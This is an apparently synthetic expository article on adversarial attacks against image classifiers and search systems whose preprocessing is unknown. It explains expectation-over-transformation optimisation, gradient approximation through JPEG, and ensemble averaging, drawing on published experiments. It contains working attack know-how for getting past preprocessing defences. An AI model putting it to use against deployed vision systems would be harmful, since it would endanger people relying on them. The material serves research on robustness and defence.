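# Adversarial attacks on systems with unknown preprocessing and architecture settings

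## What happens to an input before a model judges it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or an output of the attacker's choosing. The standard example is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong class because of changes too faint for a person to notice. Attackers usually compute such an image for one exact system. But a neural network rarely receives a picture in its original form. Software first resizes the picture, crops it, rounds its pixel values and often compresses it, with settings that differ between systems. A change that works at one image size can fail at another. Researchers who study attacks on systems with unknown settings want to know whether an attacker can still produce one input that works, typically by optimising it against many plausible settings at once, and how much weaker this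 makes the attack.

### What the attacker changes and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), adds to the definition the condition that the altered input should still resemble a valid one to a human. Researchers usually enforce this with a perturbation budget, a bound ε on the size of the change δ that turns the original image x into the altered image x′ = x + δ. Size can mean the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. It can also mean the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes and lets an attacker choose between large changes to a few pixels and small changes to many. Pixel values in ordinary image files run from 0 to 255. In the main experiments of *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio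 (2016) kept ε at 16 or below because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

To find a good δ, the attacker needs a loss J(x, y), a number that rises as the model's confidence in the correct class y falls. The gradient of J with respect to the pixels shows which way to push each one. The cheapest method takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Iterative methods take many small steps and clip the result to the perturbation budget after each one. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so they lower the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

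In a white-box attack, the attacker computes this gradient with full knowledge of the system. Wiyatno and colleagues take that to mean the model's architecture and parameters. When settings are the issue, the definition must also cover the configuration: resolution, interpolation, crop, compression, pooling and the choice of network. An attacker who has every parameter of a network but guesses the wrong image size is not a white-box attacker in this sense. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters, though some can query the system and read its answers. In a partial-knowledge attack, the attacker has some of this information, for example the network but not the resolution. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls these attacks grey-box.

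An attacker without the target's parameters can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds on a system it was not computed for. Attacks can transfer, but they lose some of their effect. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) compared three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. With changes that were at most slightly visible, attacks computed on the same network reduced accuracy to between 10 and 20 percent, while attacks computed on a different network reduced it to between 40 and 60 percent in the worst case.

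### The pipeline

It helps to write the whole system as a chain of functions:

output = d(h(g(t(x))))

The preprocessing, t, is everything that happens to the input before it reaches the network. The network, g, turns the processed image into a grid of numbers called activations. Pooling, h, reduces that grid to one vector, and the decision, d, turns the vector into an answer. In a classifier, d picks the class with the highest score; in an image search engine, it compares the vector with those of stored images and ranks them by similarity. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) combines everything after t into a single classifier f and writes f ∘ t. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) treats g and h separately and adds an optional step, called whitening, that recentres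 and rescales the pooled vector.

Any step in the chain may be hidden from the attacker. In Tolias and colleagues' study, the attacker has the network's parameters but may not know the resolution, the pooling or the whitening. Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the system and can only submit images and read the labels it returns. When the input is a printed photograph or a road sign, the printer and the camera add steps before t, and nobody has exact formulas for those steps.

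A wrong guess about the preprocessing t greatly weakens an attack because the attacker controls x, but the loss depends on t(x). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is the gradient at t(x) backpropagated through t. An attacker with the wrong t therefore computes the gradient at the wrong image and then maps it back to the wrong pixels.

### Cropping and resizing

Cropping is the simplest case. Most classifiers take square images, so software cuts off the edges, along with any changes the attacker made there. A centre crop from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 pixels removes 23 percent of the picture. An even change spread over the full image therefore has a Euclidean norm 256/224 times as large as necessary, a modest excess of about 14 percent. Cropping hinders the attacker more if it moves or enlarges the surviving pattern, because the pattern then no longer lines up with the positions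 for which the attacker computed it.

Resizing offers more ways to go wrong. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps one pixel out of each block and ignores the rest; other methods take weighted averages of neighbouring pixels. Take a block of four pixels that becomes a single pixel, and suppose the attacker has changed the four values by (8, 0, 0, 0). If nearest-neighbour resizing keeps the first pixel, a change of 8 reaches the network. If the software averages the block, the change is 2. (If it keeps some other pixel, the change is 0.)

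An optimiser would produce a pattern like (8, 0, 0, 0) for nearest-neighbour resizing, because the gradient is zero for every pixel that the software discards. With the same Euclidean budget of 8, an attacker who expects averaging would choose (4, 4, 4, 4), which changes the resized pixel by 4 under either method. A wrong guess about the method therefore weakens only the first attack, whose effect falls from 8 to 2. The second still changes the pixel by 4, although an attacker who knew that the software used nearest-neighbour resizing could have changed it by 8.

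The same reasoning covers the usual interpolation methods. As Sitawarin and colleagues point out, each is equivalent to multiplication by a fixed matrix M. Adding a perturbation δ to an image x therefore changes the network's input by M(x + δ) − Mx = Mδ, whatever the picture shows. Shrinking an image from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 turns 1,048,576 numbers per colour channel into 50,176, so an attacker can alter the original in more than 95 percent of its independent directions without changing the shrunken image. Image-scaling attacks exploit this by making a large picture that shows one thing at full size and another when shrunk, and they need no weakness in the network.

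Image libraries can implement the same named interpolation method differently. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) compared libraries that offer filters with the same names (bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos). These filters differ in how they weight neighbouring pixels. In textbook signal processing, the filter widens as the image shrinks, so that every original pixel contributes to the result. The Python library PIL did this. With their default flags at the time, OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow used a fixed-width filter, which skips most pixels at large reductions and behaves much like nearest-neighbour resizing.

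Parmar and colleagues measured how resizing methods affect images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the activations they produce in a standard network. They shrank the same face photographs from 1024 to 299 pixels in several ways and took PIL's bicubic filter as the reference. The distance from the reference was 0.64 for PIL's bilinear filter, 4.36 for PyTorch's bilinear filter and 7.43 for nearest-neighbour resizing. Changing the library made more difference than changing from bicubic to bilinear within PIL. Resizing probably affects adversarial changes more than it affects these ordinary photographs. Tolias and colleagues noticed that different bilinear implementations gave different vectors for the same image, traced this to fine detail in the picture, and observed that adversarial changes tend to consist of fine detail.

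### Rounding and compression

An optimiser works with continuous numbers, but common image files store each value as an integer from 0 to 255, so saving an image rounds its values (quantisation). If an attacker changes a pixel from 120 to 120.4, the file will still contain 120. Rounding hardly matters for normal pictures, where Parmar and colleagues put its effect on FID below 0.01, but it can matter a good deal when the attacker may change each pixel by only one or two grey levels. Rounding also has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, so an attacker needs a smooth approximation to include it in the gradient computation.

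A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at lower resolution. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a table and rounds the result to an integer, with larger divisors at lower quality settings. For example, if the divisor for a fine pattern is 16 and its strength in the original image is 30, the decoder restores it as 32. If an attacker raises the strength to 35, the decoder still restores 32, so compression removes the change. If the attacker raises it to 42, the decoder restores 48, so compression enlarges the change from 12 to 16. JPEG therefore erases some components of an adversarial change and enlarges others.

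*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed JPEG compression as a defence that needs no knowledge of the attack or the model, since JPEG discards details people do not notice and adversarial changes are meant to go unnoticed. Compression also changes clean images more than their appearance suggests. At PIL's default quality of 75, Parmar and colleagues found an FID of 21 between compressed and uncompressed copies of the same faces, though the copies look identical to a viewer. For comparison, StyleGAN2, a strong image generator of the period, scored about 3 against real photographs.

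### Pooling

Hidden settings do not end at the network's input. For each of its feature maps (often 256, 512 or 2,048 of them) the network produces a grid of activations, one per image region, and pooling reduces each grid to a single number. Radenović, Tolias and Chum (2017), in *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*, introduced a family of pooling operations for image search that they call generalised-mean pooling, or GeM:

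GeM(x) = (mean of xᵖ)^(1/p)

The activations are never negative, so their powers are well defined. With p = 1 the formula gives the plain average, known in image search research as SPoC. As p grows towards infinity, it approaches the maximum, known as MAC. Average pooling is common in classifiers, according to *MultiGrain* (2019), while designers of search systems prefer operations that give more weight to a few distinctive regions. Radenović and colleagues learned the exponent during training, and in one of their networks it settled at 2.92.

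Two different grids of activations can pool to the same number. With p = 3, the grids (0, 0, 0, 3.17) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a mean cube of about 8, so both give a GeM value of about 2. Their averages are 0.79 and 2, and their maxima are 3.17 and 2. An attacker who wants one image to pass for another in a search engine may optimise until the GeM values agree and still have a mismatch under average or maximum pooling, as Tolias and colleagues found in practice.

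The optimisation can move towards such mismatches. The slope of GeM with respect to one activation is proportional to that activation raised to the power p − 1. With p = 1 every region counts equally, whereas with p = 3 an activation twice as large has four times the slope, so the attacker's steps mainly change regions where activations are already large. Search systems then scale the pooled vector to unit length, which cancels any error that is proportionally the same in every feature map, so the harm comes from errors that differ between maps.

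### Early tests of fragility, 2015 to 2017

Before anyone had a general method for dealing with unknown transformations, several groups checked whether existing adversarial images still fooled models after being transformed. Luo and colleagues tested cropping. For AlexNet, one of their three networks, top-5 accuracy was 78.4 percent on clean images and 0.5 percent on adversarial ones. Cropping the adversarial images to the main object and enlarging the crop restored accuracy to 78.0 percent. Anticipating the crop helped an attacker little, because images computed for the cropped view reduced accuracy to 1.8 percent, but a slightly shifted crop restored it to 76.8 percent. Luo and colleagues argued that training had taught the networks to recognise objects at many positions and sizes, and that this tolerance did not extend to the adversarial pattern.

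Those recoveries somewhat overstate how well cropping works, because Luo and colleagues had searched for the smallest change that caused an error, which leaves an attack with almost no margin. With a fixed, barely visible amount of change, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points. The attacker could also cause errors despite the crop by making the change about five to eight times larger.

Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial images for the Inception v3 classifier with full access to its parameters, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the cropped photographs through the same classifier. They did not try to make the images robust to printing and photographing, so they described their success rates as a lower bound. They reported accuracy and a destruction rate, which is the share of images that no longer fooled the classifier after being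 printed and photographed, out of those that had fooled it in digital form. They tested each method with ε = 16 on 102 randomly chosen images.

| Method | Accuracy on digital adversarial images | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-size step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

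On paper the order reverses, with the method that was nearly perfect on the computer doing worst and the crudest one losing little of its effect. Accuracy on photographs of clean images was between 71 and 80 percent, so even the least durable attack still lowered accuracy somewhat. When Kurakin and colleagues selected only images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence, the iterative attacks survived less often than before. They took this as a sign that such attacks depend on fragile combinations of exact pixel values. In separate digital tests, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5 percent of the adversarial images from the first two methods and fewer than 20 percent from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90 percent of the images from the iterative methods.

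Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, also tested the effect of distance. They attacked YOLO, a network that locates objects in a scene, with altered stop-sign images, which they printed and photographed from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For the iterative attack, the destruction rate rose from 32 percent at the shorter distance to 86 percent at the longer one. But for signs altered by the one-step method to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, the rate fell from 70 percent up close to 22 percent further away, probably because the pattern was coarser. When the team drove a car towards altered signs, the detector rarely went wrong; in one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames. They concluded that altered signs pose little threat to a car that takes a vote across successive frames.

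The evidence for that conclusion was weak. YOLO detected only 28 percent of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack wasted effort on parts of the detector's output that had nothing to do with stop signs. They also left open whether someone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. Five months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, reported physical objects that fooled detectors, but the changes they needed were large and visible. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, acknowledged that the early failures suggested real systems might not be at risk, then showed otherwise by including the expected transformations in the optimisation.

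*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment with budgets between 2 and 16, using an iPhone 13 Pro to photograph the printed images. Printing destroyed the plain digital attacks, a stronger effect than Kurakin and colleagues had seen. Attacks of the same kind that accounted for the distortion during optimisation survived, and in many cases they reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

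## How averaging over configurations produces an attack

Athalye and colleagues include transformations in the optimisation, a method they call expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for one image that does well on average over a range of transformations.

### The objective

An ordinary targeted attack on a known classifier looks for the altered image x′ that makes the target class y* as probable as possible:

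maximise log P(y* | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

EOT adds a distribution T of transformations. A transformation t drawn from T turns the attacker's image x′ into the image t(x′) that the classifier receives. Writing E for the average over T and d for a measure of distance, the attacker solves:

maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

The pixels of x′ must also stay within the valid range. When the configuration is hidden, T is a list of guesses with a probability for each. An attacker who thinks a service probably shrinks images to 224 pixels, but might shrink them to 299, gives 224 more weight. T can also be continuous. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues randomly sampled a scale between 0.9 and 1.4, a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, a shift, a change in brightness and random noise.

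The constraint limits the expected distance between the two images after the transformation, not the distance between the files. Athalye and colleagues chose this because they also attacked three-dimensional objects, where x is a colour pattern, t(x) is a picture of the object with that pattern, and the difference that matters is the one people see on the object. When the input is an uploaded file, changes that every candidate resizing method discards don't count towards the limit, but someone who opens the file at full size would see them. An attacker who needs the file itself to look unaltered should limit x′ − x directly, as Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner do when they attack randomised preprocessing in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022).

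In practice Athalye and colleagues solved a relaxed problem that turns the constraint into a penalty:

maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here λ sets how heavily visible change is penalised, and d is the Euclidean distance in LAB, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The attacker can estimate both terms from the same random samples and does not need a complicated projection onto the set of permitted images. But the penalty puts no hard limit on the change, so the attacker picks a λ, checks how large the change is, and tries another value if necessary.

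### One step of the optimisation

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from samples. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw n transformations from T.
2. Apply each one to the current image x′ and run the network on each result.
3. Compute each loss and backpropagate it through the network and then through the transformation, down to the pixels of x′.
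4. Average the n gradients.
5. Move x′ a short way along the average, or along its sign.
6. Clip the result to the perturbation budget and to valid pixel values.

The attacker then repeats the step with newly sampled configurations. Gradients from different configurations can be averaged because the attacker backpropagates through each transformation to the original image. One configuration may shrink the image to 224 pixels and another to 299, but both gradients are taken with respect to the original image's pixels.

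The four-pixel block from the discussion of resizing shows the effect. Suppose the attacker wants to brighten the single pixel that the block becomes, and thinks nearest-neighbour resizing (which keeps the first pixel) and plain averaging are equally likely. The two gradients are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and their mean is (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). Scaled to the same Euclidean budget of 8, this gives a change of about (7.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The resized pixel rises by 7.6 under nearest-neighbour resizing and by 3.0 under averaging. An attacker who knew the method would achieve 8 and 4 respectively, so the compromise loses little. Under a maximum-norm budget it would lose nothing, because raising all four pixels by the full amount is the best possible change for both methods.

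*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the report on a 2017 contest organised by Google Brain, describes a full-scale version of this attack. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, averaged the loss over seven classifiers and over small random projective transformations, which distort a picture as a change of camera angle would. Where the classifiers took different input sizes, he put a differentiable resizing layer in front of them. The contest did not give attackers the true label, so he used his own classifier's prediction instead.

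### Fixed ensembles and random samples

Huang's attack combined a fixed list of networks with random transformations. With a fixed ensemble, the attacker averages over the same members at every step and can track each member's loss. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a fixed ensemble in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, summing the loss over nine fixed crops of each handwritten-digit image.

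Each added setting multiplies the number of configurations. Five resolutions, three interpolation methods and four JPEG qualities make 60 configurations, and five possible pooling exponents raise that to 300. Averaging over all of them takes 300 passes through the network at every step. An attacker who samples ten configurations per step needs only ten passes, however many configurations there are. Sampling can also cover a continuous range, which makes it harder for the optimiser to overfit to a few listed values. For their three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses per step, but reused up to 80 percent of them from the previous step because new poses took a lot of computation.

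Random sampling makes the gradient noisy. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner use a standard result for smooth, convex problems to show why this matters. After s steps, the remaining error is of the order of

1/s + σ/√s

where σ measures how widely the gradient estimates scatter. Averaging n independent samples divides σ by √n, so an attacker needs four times as many samples to halve the noise. The noise term then becomes σ/√(ns), where σ now refers to a single sample, and depends only on the total number of gradients computed. Ten samples in each of 100 steps leave as much noise as one sample in each of 1,000 steps. Neural-network losses are not convex, so this is only a guide, but it explains why an attack with a single sample per step can work: successive steps average out some of the noise. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reaches a related conclusion from the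 other side, namely that most randomised preprocessing defences have too little randomness to resist even standard gradient attacks.

Published experiments on randomised defences give no single number of samples that is enough:

- *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten samples per step and found no significant gain beyond that.
- *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a large gain from one sample to five. Going from five to ten added little and took much longer, because the extra passes did not fit in memory at the same time.
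- *DRIFT* (2025) compared five, ten and twenty samples, and the attack grew stronger each time. With a budget of one grey level per pixel, going from ten to twenty lowered the defended model's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. With a budget of eight grey levels it lowered accuracy by 6.3 points.

The *DRIFT* result suggests that an attacker with a larger budget gains more from an accurate gradient. A test that stops at ten samples may therefore underestimate the attack, especially at larger budgets.

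Attackers can also reduce noise without more samples, for instance by using momentum, which carries part of each gradient into later steps so that earlier samples still contribute. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner attacked a classifier that applied random transformations to pictures from ten ImageNet classes. Ordinary EOT lowered its accuracy from 89 to 70 percent. Their best attack lowered it to 6 percent with the same perturbation budget. It combined several momentum terms, a different loss, and a change to backpropagation that gives more weight to the network's skip connections (links that bypass some of its layers). Without momentum, accuracy fell only to 51 percent. The attack's success levelled off only after more than a thousand steps. When averaging over configurations appears to fail, poor optimisation is therefore a serious possible cause.

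### When a step has no useful gradient

Backpropagation needs a slope for every operation between the pixels and the loss. Cropping and the usual resizing methods are linear, so they have one, but the rounding inside JPEG has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a remedy called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real operation in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For an operation that changes the image only slightly, such as light compression, the substitute can be the identity function, so the attacker computes the gradient at the compressed image and applies it unchanged to the original.

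In the earlier JPEG example, the attacker wants to strengthen a pattern that has strength 30, and the divisor is 16. The true gradient is zero, so an attack that used it would never start. If the attacker substitutes the identity when computing the gradient, the attack keeps increasing the strength, for example in steps of 3. The decoder still restores 32 at strengths of 33, 36 and 39, but at 42 it restores 48.

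Athalye, Carlini and Wagner stress that the smooth function should be used only in the backward pass. When they used it in both passes, attacks became many times weaker or failed completely. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong.

The substitute should replace as little of the preprocessing as possible. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the picture. The defence's designers had tested it by substituting the identity function for all of the preprocessing. *On Adaptive Attacks* averages the gradient over 40 random deletion patterns, and notes that an attacker could approximate only the reconstruction, because the deletion step already has a usable gradient.

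Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner measured how much this matters on BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations. They compared the identity function with small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation. The figures are the classifier's accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Gradient used for the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
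|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| True gradient where one exists, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| True gradient throughout | – | 26.1% |

The imitations did worse than pretending that the transformations were not there. One likely reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a crop can move content much further. For a hidden image pipeline, then, the attacker should use the true gradients of cropping and resizing and keep the approximation for rounding. (A smooth version of JPEG is another option.)

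### Averaging losses, probabilities or logits

The EOT objective averages log-probabilities, that is, losses. An attacker could instead average the probabilities first and take the logarithm afterwards. Suppose the target class has probability p₁, …, pₙ in the n configurations. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises one of these:

average of losses = −(1/n) Σ log pₖ

loss of the average = −log((1/n) Σ pₖ)

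The function −log is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. Jensen's inequality therefore implies that the average of the −log probabilities is at least as large as −log of the average probability. The two are equal only if all the probabilities are equal.

If the target probabilities on two configurations are 0.5 and 0.5, the loss of the average probability and the average of the losses are both 0.69. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, the loss of the average is still 0.69, but the average of the losses is 2.31. Averaging losses therefore heavily penalises an image that works on one configuration and fails on the other, while averaging probabilities scores it the same as an image with a probability of 0.5 on both.

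The gradients differ too. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. The average of the losses has a slope of size (1 − pₖ)/n with respect to the target's logit in configuration k. That is 0.005 where the attack has already succeeded and 0.495 where it has failed, so nearly all the optimization effort goes to the configuration where it has failed. For the loss of the average, the slope is pₖ(1 − pₖ)/Σp, about 0.01 in both configurations.

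FatFingers, a team in the 2017 contest, argued for averaging the networks' losses rather than their probabilities. The average loss is at least as large as the loss of the averaged probabilities, so minimising the first also forces the second down. Taking the sum outside the logarithm also separates the networks from one another. In the team's targeted attacks, averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities for a given number of steps.

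By contrast, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner found that averaging losses was the weakest of the four objectives they compared. Averaging probabilities was better, and averaging logits was better still. They attribute these differences to noise, since the stronger objectives' gradients varied less.

Another explanation is that their attack was untargeted. In that case pₖ is the probability of the correct class, and the attacker wants to lower it. The slopes are the same as before, but they now concentrate the effort on the wrong configurations. A configuration that is still 99 percent sure of the correct class gets a slope of 0.005, and one that the attack has already fooled gets 0.495. The attacker can raise the average loss without limit by continuing to lower pₖ for a configuration that is already fooled. Jensen's inequality does not help, because raising the larger quantity need not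 raise the smaller one. The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither shows that one kind of average is best for every attack.

Averaging logits avoids both kinds of distortion. The team that won both attack tracks of the contest used a weighted sum of the logits of several networks. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner averaged the logits over random transformations and maximised the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. This loss has the same slope regardless of a configuration's confidence.

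Papers use the name EOT for several of these averages. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner write the objective as the expected output of the classifier, and *Stochastic Security* (2020) takes the gradient of a loss on averaged logits. Two attacks called EOT can therefore differ considerably in strength.

### A linear example

A small linear model illustrates a drawback of averaging. Let the vector d be the attacker's change to the input, with length at most 1, and let gₖ be the gradient in configuration k. The attack's score in configuration k is gₖ · d, and the attack succeeds there if the score exceeds 0.9.

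Suppose the gradients in configurations 1 and 2 are g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (0, 2). A white-box attack on configuration 1 uses the direction d = (1, 0), which scores 2 in configuration 1 but 0 in configuration 2. The average gradient is (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. An attack in this direction succeeds in both configurations, scoring 1.41 in each, which is 29 percent less than the white-box attack scores in configuration 1.

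With n gradients of length 2, all at right angles, the averaged attack scores 2/√n in each configuration. With four configurations the score is 1.0, which is enough to succeed. With five it is 0.89, and the attack fails in all of them. An attacker who left one of the five out would still succeed in the other four. Adding a configuration to the average can therefore make an attack that worked in every configuration fail in all of them, even though the average score hardly changes.

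The attack works again with a larger budget. In this model, the change must have a length of more than 0.45√n for n configurations, which is 1.01 for five configurations and 4.5 for a hundred. Athalye and colleagues noticed in practice too that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. An image that must stay adversarial under rotation of up to 30 degrees needs less change than one that must also stay adversarial under shifting and rescaling. For some distributions, no budget is large enough. If the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, for example, the attacker's changes never reach the network.

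Huang ran into this limit in the 2017 contest, where the rules capped the change to each pixel at 16 grey levels or fewer. Random transformations sharply reduced the success of his targeted attacks, even on networks he had full access to, so he left the transformations out. With them, the attacks still caused errors, but usually not the chosen one. It is harder to produce one particular class in every configuration than to cause any error.

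Gradients can also oppose each other. If g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 0), the average is zero and no direction has a positive score in both configurations. Partial conflicts appear in large ensembles. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the gradients of up to 30 image classifiers and found that the average shrank towards zero as they added models. They suspect that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks point in roughly random directions. In the linear model, random directions are enough to cause this shrinkage, since the average of n perpendicular gradients of length 2 has length 2/√n. Liu and colleagues got better results from optimisers that reduce the variance of the gradients or favour directions on which the models agree.

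### Average or worst case

Averaging also goes wrong when some configurations respond much more strongly than others. Let g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1). The average gradient points along (4, 1), and the attack scores 3.88 in configuration 1 and 0.24 in configuration 2. Almost the entire budget goes to configuration 1, which needed less than a quarter of it.

An attacker who wants to succeed everywhere can maximise the lowest score instead:

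maximise over d the minimum over k of gₖ · d

The solution, d = (0.24, 0.97), scores 0.97 in both configurations and succeeds in both, although the sum of the scores drops from 4.12 to 1.94.

A loss that saturates, or flattens out, once the attack has succeeded gets close to this result without an explicit minimum. Suppose the loss in each configuration is 1 minus the score, but never less than 0. Once configuration 1 reaches a score of 1, it no longer contributes to the gradient, and the attacker can use the rest of the budget on configuration 2. Minimizing the average loss then gives scores of 1.0 and 0.97. The cross-entropy loss of a targeted attack saturates in a similar way, because it approaches zero as the target's probability approaches 1. Cross-entropy does not saturate this way in an untargeted attack, and neither does the gap between logits.

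Several contest teams added their own rules for which networks to include in the average at each step. FatFingers left out any network whose loss was already small enough. Huang chose the classifiers for each step by trial and error, after noticing that undefended networks were usually fooled within three or four steps and contributed little after that.

The worst-case objective is too cautious for an attacker who has good estimates of how likely each configuration is and doesn't need the attack to work on all of them, because one very resistant configuration, however improbable, could use up the budget. It makes more sense if the attacker has no idea which configuration is the real one, or needs the same image to work on all of them. In the first situation, the attacker wants to maximise the probability of success, which is the weighted share of configurations above the threshold. This share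 has no useful gradient, since it changes only when a configuration crosses the threshold, so attackers use the average loss instead.

The contest scored attacks by their average success over all defences, and the organisers calculated worst cases only afterwards. The winning untargeted attack fooled defences 78 percent of the time on average, but only 14 percent in its worst case.

### More candidates and transfer to new ones

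Perpendicular gradients are a pessimistic assumption, because configurations of one system usually have something in common. Suppose instead that all the gradients have length 2 and that every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The averaged attack then scores

2√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

on each of the n candidates. On a held-out configuration, one that the attacker did not include but that is equally similar to the others, it scores

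2ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For ρ = 0.25 this gives:

| Number of candidates | Score on each candidate | Score on a held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 13 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

As the attacker adds candidate configurations, the score on each candidate falls and the score on new configurations rises, until both approach 2√ρ. With 13 candidates, the score on new configurations just passes the threshold of 0.9. If ρ were below about 0.2, that score would stay below the threshold however many candidates the attacker added.

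*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches similar conclusions for ensembles of networks. Its theory also applies to preprocessing, because a network behind a different resizing step is a different function of the original pixels. Yao, Zhang and colleagues treat surrogate models the way learning theory treats training data. They define the transferability error as the gap in expected loss, over all models the attacker might face, between the best possible adversarial example and the one the attacker found. They prove an upper limit on this gap that falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N surrogates. The limit is looser if the surrogates depend on one another, so near-copies of one model help less than varied models.

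For a squared loss, they also split the expected loss of an adversarial example exactly into the loss of the models' average prediction and the variance across the models' predictions. This suggests choosing surrogates that are both effective and diverse. In their experiments with small networks, which used up to 18 surrogates at a time, success rose with the number of models. But the variance was at least ten times smaller than the loss, so diversity in this sense contributed little.

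Liu and colleagues tested larger ensembles, drawing between 1 and 64 surrogates from a pool of ImageNet classifiers and attacking models outside the pool. The success rate of targeted attacks grew with the logarithm of the ensemble size. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so an attacker who averages over 32 models needs about 32 more to get the same gain again. With few surrogates, the results depended heavily on which ones they drew.

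Liu and colleagues' theorem is less informative than their experiment. It predicts that the excess loss falls as D/(2T), where D is the number of input values and T the number of surrogates. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with 64 surrogates the formula gives an excess loss of about 1,200, while the losses in such experiments are around 10 or less. The formula only becomes accurate for ensembles far larger than anyone uses. Liu and colleagues treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges and do not derive the logarithmic rule from it.

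All these results assume that the candidates resemble the target. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. It bounds the loss of attack strength on new models by a term that measures how differently the attacker's and the target's models respond to adversarial examples. Drawing more samples from the wrong distribution does not reduce that term. An attacker who averages over a hundred configurations that all use bilinear interpolation still has no guarantee against a system that uses nearest-neighbour resizing.

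## How attack strength and its loss are measured

Measuring what an attacker loses and gains by averaging over configurations takes four results:

- **W**, the success of a white-box attack on the configuration for which the attacker computed it
- **M**, the success of the same attack on a different configuration
- **C**, the success of the averaged attack on configurations in the candidate set
- **H**, the success of the averaged attack on held-out configurations

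Three differences follow from them:

cost of averaging = W − C

gain from averaging = H − M

generalisation gap = C − H

The gain, the cost and the gap add up to W − M, the attacker's total loss from a wrong guess. Averaging recovers the gain but not the cost or the gap. A study that compares only C with M overstates the benefit of averaging, because C comes from configurations the attacker prepared for.

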